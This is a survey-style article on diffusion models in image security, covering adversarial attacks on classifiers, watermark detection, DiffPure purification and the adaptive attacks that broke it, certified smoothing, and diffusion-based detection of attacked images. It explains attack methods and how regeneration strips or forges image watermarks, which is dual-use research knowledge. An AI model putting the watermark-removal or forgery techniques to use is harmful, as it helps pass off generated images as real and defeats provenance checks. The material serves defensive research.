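# Diffusion-based image watermarks as a defence against adversarial attacks

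## Adversarial attacks, watermarks and the diffusion process

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from pictures. Starting from pure random noise, it generates a new picture by removing the noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, works this way. Researchers also use diffusion for image security. Some add noise to a picture that an attacker may have altered, then denoise it to try to remove the alteration. Others use added noise to tell attacked pictures from clean ones, or hide a signal in the starting noise so that a detector can later identify the generated picture's source. This work draws on two older fields, digital watermarking and the study of attacks on image classifiers.

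### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gives a wrong answer. The change is often too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-line formula for producing one, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

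x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and J the cost, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the cost. FGSM changes every pixel in that direction by the same amount, ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time, gave to a photograph.

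Their explanation starts from the weighted sums that a neural network's units compute. If an image has n values and the average weight has size m, changing each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of values, even though none of them changes by more than ε, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network that misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples got only 17.9% wrong after they trained a somewhat larger version of it on such examples. Networks trained with random noise instead still got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong. The networks were small and the figures are more than a decade old, but the result is relevant to any defence built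 on noise, because random noise and an attacker's perturbation of the same size can affect a model very differently.

The ε in FGSM is the perturbation budget, the largest change, per pixel or in total, that an attacker may make. The most common rule caps the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one colour value. Digital images usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range, with no limit on how many pixels change. Many papers write this budget as 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another common rule caps the L2 distance, the Euclidean distance over all the values, and so permits a big change in one place if the rest of the image stays the same. Budgets under the two rules are not comparable. For example, changing every value by 8/255 in a 32 by 32 colour image gives an L2 distance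 of about 1.7. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither distance is a perfect measure of what people see.

FGSM is fast but weak, so serious tests use stronger attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small FGSM steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the allowed perturbation size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argues that PGD is about the strongest attack that uses only gradients, since runs from 100,000 random starting points all ended at similar loss values. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. It found adversarial examples for every image on networks hardened by "defensive distillation", a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

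Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs a fixed set of four tuning-free attacks: two improved versions of PGD, another gradient-based attack, and one that only queries the model. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the gap exceeded 10%. All of these attacks predate 2021, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark.

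PGD is also used for defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model with PGD throughout training and teaches it the correct label for each attacked image. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The result was modest, but it was one of the few from those years that held up under later scrutiny.

### Watermarks and their detectors

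A watermark is a signal hidden in an image so that a detector can later recognise it. Embedding or detecting it requires secret information called the key. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) describe a very simple scheme in which the key is a faint random pattern w that is added to the pixels. The detector multiplies the image by w, value by value, and adds up the products. The sum stays near zero for an unmarked image, because the products mostly cancel, but is large for a marked one, because w matches the copy in the image. The detector reports "marked" if the sum is above a threshold.

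Such a mark carries no information beyond its presence and is called zero-bit. A multi-bit watermark carries a message, such as the ID of the user who generated the image; 32 bits are enough to distinguish about four billion users. Its detector reads the bits and compares them with the expected ones, and the detection threshold is the number of bits that must match.

Watermarks also differ in how they should respond to change. *Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models* (Duan, Guan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robust marks, which should survive compression, cropping, added noise and deliberate tampering, from fragile marks, which should break at the slightest modification. Robust marks suit claims about origin, while fragile marks suit checks that nobody has altered the picture. Destroying a fragile mark reveals the tampering, so an attacker wants to alter the picture and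 leave the mark intact.

A lower detection threshold catches more marked images but also flags more unmarked ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of clean or unmarked images that a detector wrongly flags. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that two published detectors of adversarial examples could catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by also flagging 40% of clean images. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, fix theirs at 5%. Watermark researchers score their detectors in the same way, but even 1% is high for a widely used watermark, because a platform that checks a million unmarked images at that rate wrongly labels 10,000 of them.

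### The diffusion process

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling pictures. The forward process takes a clean image x_0 and mixes in Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, over many steps. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which set the form that most later work follows, points out a convenient shortcut. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because the image at any step t follows directly from the clean one:

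x_t = √ā_t · x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

Here ε is a newly drawn array of random noise the same size as the image. It is unrelated to the attacker's budget, which is also written ε. The number ā_t sets the proportions of image and noise. It is the product of (1 − β_s) over all steps s up to t, where β_s is the variance of the noise that step s adds, so it starts close to 1 and falls towards 0. At ā_t = 0.9 the formula multiplies the image by about 0.95 and the noise by about 0.32. At ā_t = 0.1 these two factors are swapped, and by the last step almost nothing of the image remains.

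The network receives x_t and the step number and predicts ε. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the noise actually added. Once the network predicts the noise well, it can run the reverse process, which starts from pure noise and repeatedly estimates the noise in the current image and removes part of it until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, so its starting noise is an array in the compressed space. A decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

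In the original method, the sampler also adds fresh noise at every step, so the same starting noise can lead to different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) removed this randomness in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. At each step, their sampler, DDIM, uses the estimated noise to guess the finished picture, then mixes that guess with the same estimated noise at a slightly lower level. Generation became 10 to 50 times faster. It also became deterministic, meaning that for a given model and text prompt, the starting noise alone determines the finished image. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) counts this property among the method's key advantages.

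A deterministic process can also run backwards. DDIM inversion starts with a finished picture and takes the steps in reverse order, adding back the noise that the network estimates at each step, until it reaches an estimate of the starting noise. The result is inexact because each backward step needs the network's prediction for a noisier image that does not exist yet, so the method uses the prediction for the current image instead. The errors are usually small, and Song and colleagues report very accurate reconstructions. Inversion works with any trained diffusion model, as *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) notes.

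Inversion makes it possible to read a watermark from the starting noise, as Tree-Ring does. Defences such as DiffPure only partly noise the image, adding enough to drown out an attacker's changes, and then denoise it. Researchers call this purification when the aim is to clean an attacked image and regeneration when the aim is to remove a watermark. Because the operation is the same, advances in purifying images for classifiers tend to make watermarks easier to remove.

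### What "attack" means and what the attacker knows

The word "attack" covers three threats here. An attacker may try to fool a classifier with an image that people still read correctly. An attacker may also try to remove a watermark while keeping the image usable, for instance to pass off a generated picture as a photograph. The third threat is forgery, where the attacker adds a watermark to an image that the watermark's owner never marked, so that a real photograph tests as machine-made or a fake appears to come from a trusted source. Resistance to one threat is little evidence of resistance to the others, since a watermark that survives every attempt at removal may still be easy to copy onto other images.

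The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. A white-box attacker knows everything about the inside of the system, a black-box attacker knows nothing of it, and grey-box covers the cases between. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complain that researchers use these terms with slightly different meanings, and instead list what a defender might keep secret: the model's architecture and weights, the training method and data, the random choices made at run time, and whether outsiders may query the system. Their own white-box attacker fully knows the model and the defence, including how the defence draws its random numbers, but not which numbers it will draw. With a watermark, the defender can also keep the key secret, so an attacker may know the whole algorithm and lack only the key.

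Keeping a model secret offers limited protection, because an adversarial example made for one network often fools another trained separately for the same task. This property is called transferability. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and use them against the target.

### Why a defence has to face an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Much of the early work on defences did not test against such attacks. Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the published methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. Six did significantly worse than believed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was present and used a stronger attack. When the attacker knew the detector and searched for images that would fool both it and the classifier, five of the ten gave no added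 robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The best method switched parts of the network off at random and checked whether the output stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, but they were still invisible.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues explained why so many defences had seemed effective. Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient, and a defence can disrupt the gradient without making the model more robust. Adversarial examples still exist, but the attack fails to find them. They called this obfuscated gradients and traced it to three sources: operations that have no usable derivative, randomness, and very long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke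 six of these completely and one partially.

Two of their techniques come up in almost every later test. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with a step that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient with a similar, smooth function in place of that step. A denoiser returns nearly the picture it received, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the denoiser did nothing. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. One random draw gives a misleading gradient, so the attacker follows the average gradient over many draws.

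PixelDefend, one of the seven defences, used a generative model to move a suspect image back towards what natural images look like, much as diffusion-based purification does now. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and described an attack through the whole system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues reduced this accuracy to 9% with BPDA. Another of the seven resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and the paper proposing it called a stronger attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Diffusion-based purification combines the traits that misled people in both cases, since it draws random noise and runs a large network many times in a row, so high accuracy against plain PGD is weak evidence that it works.

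By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which their developers had tested adaptively, and circumvented every one without new techniques. The developers had typically reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without rethinking it for the new one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

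That is somewhat at odds with AutoAttack, which is designed to run without human judgement. Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimum, however, so the two positions are compatible. AutoAttack can show that a defence is broken, but a defence that passes still needs its main test. Checklists have the same limitation. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one, and later authors began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case, particularly for defences that inject random noise.

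Adversarial training withstood the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, who could not bring its accuracy below the figure Mądry and colleagues had claimed. But however many attacks fail, a single successful one can still refute a defence, so any robustness figure is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

### The same search on both sides

These lessons come from classifiers. They carry over to watermarks because, as Quiring and colleagues argue, the two fields had been working on the same problem for years without noticing. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. A watermark detector divides it into two, marked and unmarked. Write f for either system's answer, t for the change an attacker makes and d(t) for the size of that change. To fool a classifier on an image x, the attacker solves

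minimise d(t) subject to f(x + t) = a wrong class

and to remove the watermark from a marked image x̃,

minimise d(t) subject to f(x̃ + t) = unmarked.

Attacking a watermark detector is the same problem as attacking a classifier, with different labels. In both cases the attacker looks for the nearest point on the far side of a decision boundary, so a method that finds it for one kind of system may also work on the other. Bonnet and colleagues describe the similarity from the embedder's side, where hiding a message, like crafting an adversarial example, pushes an image into a chosen region.

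An attacker who can query a watermark detector often enough can map its decision boundary and work out the hidden pattern. For the simple additive scheme, the number of boundary points needed grows only in proportion to the number of pixel values. The attacker can then subtract the pattern from marked pictures to remove the watermark, or add it to other pictures to forge one. In machine learning, the same procedure is called model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it.

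Quiring and colleagues tested the parallel by applying defences from one field to the other. In watermarking, a detector can check for a run of queries close to its boundary, which suggests an attack. They added the same check to decision trees, a simple kind of classifier. An extraction attack that had previously copied whole trees then recovered at most 20% of the branches' end points before the defence blocked it. When the attacker hid the suspicious queries among harmless-looking ones, the share recovered ranged from 8% to 100% across five datasets. An attacker who knew half of the training data could copy every tree in full.

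This argument concerns how black-box attackers, who see only inputs and outputs, search for adversarial images. It does not address the shape of the decision boundary, where classifiers and watermark detectors differ. A classifier that separates cats from dogs needs a boundary that follows the actual differences between them. A watermark's designer decides which images count as marked and can make that choice depend on a secret key, which gives the designer room to make the boundary hard to find. As with a classifier, the attacker has to find a nearby image for which the detector gives the other answer.

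## DiffPure: cleaning an attacked image by adding noise and removing it

DiffPure cleans an image with a diffusion model before a classifier labels it. Nie, Guo and colleagues at NVIDIA and Caltech introduced it in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). A recent survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), calls it the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. DiffPure works with an existing classifier and needs only a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures, whereas adversarial training produces a new classifier and mostly protects against the kind of attack used in training.

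### From attacked image to label

DiffPure first runs the forward process on the incoming image, up to a chosen time t* on a scale from 0 (the untouched image) to 1 (pure noise). It then runs the reverse process from t* back to 0, which adds a little fresh noise at each step, and passes the result to the classifier. DiffPure treats every image the same way, so it doesn't need to detect attacks. Below, ā stands for ā_t at time t*.

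Nie and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. As noise increases, the distribution of attacked images moves steadily closer to the distribution of clean ones. But the same holds for any two sets of images, including cats and dogs, so noise that hides an attack also gradually hides what the picture shows. A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean original x. With high probability,

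‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √((1 − ā)/ā) + C₂ · ½ ln(1/ā)

where δ is the attacker's change and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t*. The last two terms grow with the noise, which is the argument for keeping t* small. The bound is lowest when t* is 0 and DiffPure does nothing, so it describes the cost of purification and proves nothing about its benefit.

Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1. On that scale, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by up to about 0.06. DiffPure's noise level on CIFAR-10 (t* = 0.1) is close to ā = 0.9, where the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the attacker's maximum change.

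The noise hides the attack in any single pixel but may not hide it over the whole image. As with FGSM, an attacker's changes can add up in a weighted sum, while random ones mostly cancel. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and weights of size m, the attack can shift the sum by about 0.06 · 3,072 · m, or roughly 180m, while the noise typically shifts it by 0.32 · √3,072 · m, or about 18m. A network sensitive to the attacker's pattern could still detect it in the noisy image, so much of the cleaning depends on the denoiser, which has to rebuild the picture without the pattern.

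Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* grew, while accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell. The best t* depended on the kind of attack, which a defender does not know in advance.

### The 2022 results

The original scores are now of historical interest. They were measured against a white-box attacker who knows the classifier, the diffusion model and the procedure, but not which random noise DiffPure will draw. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack and labelled 89.02% of clean images correctly. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, without extra training data, had a robust accuracy of 65.24%. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, DiffPure scored between 40.93% and 44.39% at a budget of 4/255, depending on the classifier, compared with between 35.50%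 and 39.25% for adversarial training.

DiffPure's lead was larger on attacks that the rival classifiers had not been trained on. Under one such attack, which shifts pixels instead of changing their colours, a classifier trained on L∞ attacks had 4.8% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for DiffPure.

All these figures depend on how well the attacker can compute a gradient through the defence. The denoiser runs many times, and ordinary backpropagation would keep every intermediate result in memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs a fixed amount of memory. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

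In the DiffPure paper's own experiments, making the reverse process deterministic reduced robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%. The paper presented this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. In hindsight, the result looks like a warning, because removing randomness that merely confused the attacker's gradient would produce the same drop.

### Better gradients

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned both the gradients and the choice of attack used to evaluate DiffPure. To save memory, their attack replaces the long denoising run with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and backpropagates through it directly. The resulting gradient is still approximate, but it makes the attack much stronger. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with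 direct ones.

The choice of attack mattered almost as much. DiffPure scored 63.60% under AutoAttack and 81.45% under BPDA, which approximates the defence as leaving the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this is a fair approximation for blurring and JPEG compression but a poor one for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably.

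Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a related defence that guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the input. Guidance preserved more of the image, but it also seems to have preserved more of the attack. Without guidance, the classifier correctly labelled 87.70% of clean images and 38.44% of attacked ones. With the strongest form of guidance, it correctly labelled 93.75% of clean images and 6.88% of attacked ones.

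*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) computes gradients through the actual denoising process. It stores only the intermediate images, then rebuilds and differentiates the computation one segment at a time, so the memory needed barely grows with the number of steps. An ordinary attack measures its success only at the classifier's output, and the gradient may vanish on its way back through thousands of layers. DiffAttack adds a second objective that pushes each intermediate image of the reverse process away from its counterpart in the forward process, which provides a usable signal along the whole chain. DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 46.88% on CIFAR-10, and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet with the same classifier as before.

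*ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% accuracy for DiffPure under another full-gradient attack, with a larger classifier. These separately developed attacks put DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 well below that of the adversarially trained models it had seemed to beat, and close to the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017.

### Random noise and repeated attempts

Most of this testing evaluated each finished adversarial example after purifying it only once. A real attacker can often submit the same image again, and DiffPure adds new noise each time. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues therefore purified every attacked image ten times. They reported the average accuracy and a worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as safe only if the classifier gets all ten copies right. DiffPure scored 42.54% on average and 22.66% in the worst case. For 46.3% of the images, the attack succeeded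 on some attempts and failed on others.

The worst-case figure is harsh because DiffPure makes random mistakes even when nobody is attacking. Clean images scored 90.98% on average but only 76.56% in the worst case. The worst-case measure suits a login system, where an attacker needs just one success, but is less suitable for a service that accepts each image only once.

DiffHammer also changes the attack itself. The averaging in EOT helps if one perturbation can defeat most of the random purifications, but if different purifications need different perturbations, their gradients partly cancel. DiffHammer estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. PGD with ordinary averaging left DiffPure with an average of 52.73%, ten points higher than under DiffHammer.

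Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) dispute that explanation in *DiffBreak*. They blame faulty gradients and report problems in all the earlier implementations they examined. Some attacks averaged too few random draws. In others, rounding could make the backward computation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. None included gradients through guidance, which provides an additional path from the input to the output. With corrected gradients, DiffHammer's attack reduced worst-case accuracy from 22.66% to 10.16%, and plain AutoAttack reduced it to 17.19%.

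Kassis and colleagues consider differences at that level too noisy to rank the attacks, so they compare them on a sturdier defence that purifies the image ten times and takes the majority label. AutoAttack reduced this version of DiffPure to 39.45% accuracy and DiffHammer's attack reduced it to 38.28%, a gap of three images out of 256. On GDMP, DiffHammer's attack did clearly worse, leaving accuracy at 25.39% compared with 16.80% for AutoAttack. DiffHammer's special weighting seems to add little once the gradients are correct.

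DiffPure relies on the denoiser to pull any input back towards natural images. Kassis and colleagues object that the denoiser is itself a neural network with exploitable flaws. An attack that follows the gradient through it can make it produce an image the classifier gets wrong. They present this as a theorem, but the proof largely restates the attack's objective in terms of the denoiser, and their measurements are stronger evidence.

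The original paper and the four main re-tests all used one large classifier, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their robust accuracies for DiffPure are therefore roughly comparable, although the samples of test images differ:

| Study | Single purification | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 71.29% | – | – |
| Lee and Kim | 51.13% | – | – |
| Kang and colleagues | 45.31% | – | – |
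| Wang and colleagues | 42.54% (average of ten) | 22.66% | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | – | 17.19% | 39.45% |

The majority vote recovers a good deal of accuracy but takes ten times as much computation. Even with the vote, the last attack in *DiffBreak* reduced robust accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. Kassis and colleagues adapted this attack from UnMarker, a method for removing image watermarks. It changes neighbouring pixels together, producing a smooth pattern that DiffPure's noise masks much less effectively than sharp changes to individual pixels.

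This attack keeps its changes small using LPIPS, a perceptual metric that uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. It has no per-pixel budget, so its results are not comparable with those at 8/255. Adversarial training gave no protection either, as DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier scored 0.78%.

### The defenders' replies

Some defenders accept much of the criticism. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) considers an attacker who also knows the random draws. It concludes that these defences mainly use randomness to evade attacks and cannot remove a perturbation. It proposes including adversarial perturbations in the diffusion model's training. *ADBM* similarly trains a model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones. Both methods are less convenient than DiffPure because they need more than an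 off-the-shelf diffusion model.

Lee and Kim kept the ready-made model and purified each image eight times, adding less noise in the early rounds than in the later ones. In their own test on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 55.82%, nine points above DiffPure and ten below the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it was 42.15%, against 39.11% for adversarial training, although the ImageNet attack ran for only a tenth as many steps. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked the same defence with twice the perturbation limit, and accuracy settled at an average of 28.1%. That attack took two days on two data-centre GPUs, so the computation required still gives this defence some protection.

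In 2022, Nie and colleagues found that combining purification with an adversarially trained classifier improved robust accuracy. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack and found that the combination reduced it. One adversarially trained classifier scored 69.03% alone and 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier. Wang and colleagues also found that purification weakened such classifiers in most cases.

MimicDiffusion departs further from the original design by generating a new picture from pure noise, with the suspect image used only as guidance. Its developers reported more than 92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that this test had not computed meaningful gradients, because it left out the guidance, which is the only route by which the input affects the answer. When they included that route, robust accuracy under a majority vote fell to 25.78% on one classifier and 27.73%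 on another, below DiffPure's.

The amount of noise can also be set separately for each image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) replaces the fixed t* with one that depends on the diffusion model's response to each input. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested this on images of web-shop pages, as an AI agent would receive them. In that test, robustness came from the overall noise level, and estimating the level from each image added nothing. The test used a grey-box attacker who did not know the defence. A defence can do much worse against attackers who know it, as in the same paper, where simple JPEG compression kept 40.0% accuracy against attackers unaware of it and 8.3% against attackers who had adapted to it.

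Several papers from 2026 report higher scores for their purifiers, but often from tests with known weaknesses. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) uses more noise in both directions and reports a record 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255. It measured this with AutoAttack, which overstated DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 17 points in Lee and Kim's comparison. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a form of BPDA, the type of attack that left DiffPure at 81.45%. *TARO* (2026) addresses the low-frequency attack, which reduced a variant of DiffPure to 0.0%, and reports that its own purifier remained substantially more robust.

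Tests of diffusion purifiers have improved. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) evaluates its defence using PGD with EOT and exact gradients, on the grounds that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) makes exact gradients feasible for long purification runs and checks the results over repeated random draws. Now that these methods are available, a new purifier tested only with AutoAttack or BPDA deserves little confidence.

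### A guarantee within a small radius

All the robust accuracies so far come from attacks. A certified defence instead proves that no change below a given size can alter the answer. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) obtained such proofs with a diffusion model in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They built on randomised smoothing, which turns a classifier f into a steadier one, g, by a vote over noisy copies of the image:

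g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[f(x + z) = c]

Here z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has probability p above one half, no change with an L2 size below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter g's answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, this radius is about 0.5. A small shift of the image moves the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions overlap too much for a clear majority to change. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every weight in the system, because the proof does not rely on any attack having failed.

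Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so Carlini and colleagues denoise the pictures with a diffusion model before classifying them. They choose the time step at which the model's noise matches the noise added for the vote, which happens when σ² = (1 − ā)/ā. Their method denoises in a single step, unlike DiffPure. Further steps add new noise and can introduce details that weren't in the original picture, and the classifier was more accurate on pictures denoised in one step.

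On ImageNet, they certified 71.1% of images as correctly labelled within an L2 radius of 0.5 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), 14 points above the previous best. The share falls to 54.3% at a radius of 1, 29.5% at 2 and 13.1% at 3. The denoiser misestimates the noise in its input, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) corrects for this and raises certified accuracy.

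These radii are very small. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a radius of 0.5 allows each colour value to change by about a third of one 8-bit step if all values change equally. An attack that uses its full budget of 4/255 on every value has an L2 size of about 6, twelve times the certified radius. Kassis and colleagues similarly object that a change can exceed the radius and still be hard to see.

The proof also takes a lot of computation and is not quite certain. Carlini and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture to estimate p. *LipNeXt* (2026) points out that, because p is an estimate, a smoothing method can occasionally certify an image whose classification an attacker can in fact change. Such methods typically keep the error rate below 0.1%, which *LipNeXt* still considers too high for security-critical uses.

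### Why purification threatens watermarks

A purifier can remove a faint pattern whether an attacker or the picture's owner added it. *Fragile by Design* (2025) tested patterns that people add to photographs of themselves to stop image generators from learning their faces. The patterns worked well, but running the photographs through DiffPure removed the protection completely. DiffPure could also remove a watermark hidden in fine pixel detail. The added noise alone may not erase the watermark, because a detector that sums over the whole image can still find a faint pattern, as in the weighted sum above. But the denoiser then rebuilds the fine detail from what it has learned about natural images, and may leave the watermark out.

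DiffPure's poor record against adaptive attacks is little reason to expect a watermark to survive regeneration. An attacker on a classifier can study a fixed purifier and design a perturbation to get through it, but a watermark's owner has to mark the image before the attacker chooses a purifier to regenerate it.

Tests in which the attack ignores the purifier are therefore more informative about watermarks than about classifiers. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), AutoAttack reduced an ImageNet classifier to 0% accuracy at a budget of 4/255. After purification, the classifier labelled 65.6% of the same attacked images correctly, close to its 69.0% on clean ones. The attack targeted only the classifier, so this result is weak evidence that purification is a good defence, but it does show that a purifier can neutralise a faint pattern not designed to survive purification.

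*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes a protective pattern that remains effective after purification, although its designers needed white-box access to the models involved. The smooth perturbations in *DiffBreak* also survived, which suggests that coarse patterns are harder to remove than fine ones. However, a watermark's owner has to choose a pattern without knowing which purifier someone will later use on it. Even when nobody is trying to remove watermarks, a platform that purifies uploaded pictures to protect its own classifier may erase them, so it has to check for watermarks first and keep the original files.

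## Added noise layers as a watermark for detecting attacked images

A defender who cannot reliably clean an attacked image may still be able to detect and reject it. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) used a diffusion model to build such a detector in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*. Walgama (2025) adapted their idea in an undergraduate thesis at the University of Colombo, *Diffusion Inspired Image Watermarking against Adversarial Attacks*. Walgama replaces the diffusion model with a few layers of added noise and calls them a watermark. The reported accuracy is close to perfect, but the tests do not show what the detector has learned to recognise.

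### A round trip to noise and back

The detector of Lorenz and colleagues uses DDIM inversion to estimate an image's starting noise, then generates a new image from that noise. The new image closely resembles the original, but if someone has attacked the original, the two differ in small, characteristic ways. Lorenz and colleagues' explanation is that the model has learned only what ordinary images look like, and an attacked image lies slightly outside that range. *DADet* (2025) uses a related effect, the growth of perturbations during the reverse process, to protect diffusion models that take an image as input.

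Unlike purification with DiffPure, this round trip is deterministic and does not have to remove the perturbation, because the aim is only to recognise the attack. A ResNet, an ordinary image classifier, recognises attacks after training on regenerated images labelled "clean" or "attacked".

Lorenz and colleagues prepared 10,000 clean images and 10,000 attacked ones for each attack, kept only the attacked images that fooled the target model, and set aside a tenth of the images for testing. The table gives some of the ImageNet results. The false positive rate varies by row, which suggests that they trained a separate detector for each attack.

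| Attack | Accuracy | Attacked images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1/255 | 96.30% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 99.95% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 93.15% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 99.75% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 98.65% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 88.85% | 9.9% | 12.4% |

Small perturbations are the hardest to detect. Accuracy was lowest against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. Larger images improved detection, with accuracy against PGD at 1/255 rising to 97.95% at 512 by 512 pixels. In the full results, the figures for DeepFool, another attack that seeks small changes, match those for a black-box attack called Square in every column, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

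It is unclear how much the diffusion model contributes. An earlier detector, which examines the frequencies in an image and in the classifier's internal features, does about as well without one. Against AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 97.12% accuracy, compared with 95.75% for the diffusion-based detector. Lorenz and colleagues do not report how well their ResNet does when trained on the images without the round trip.

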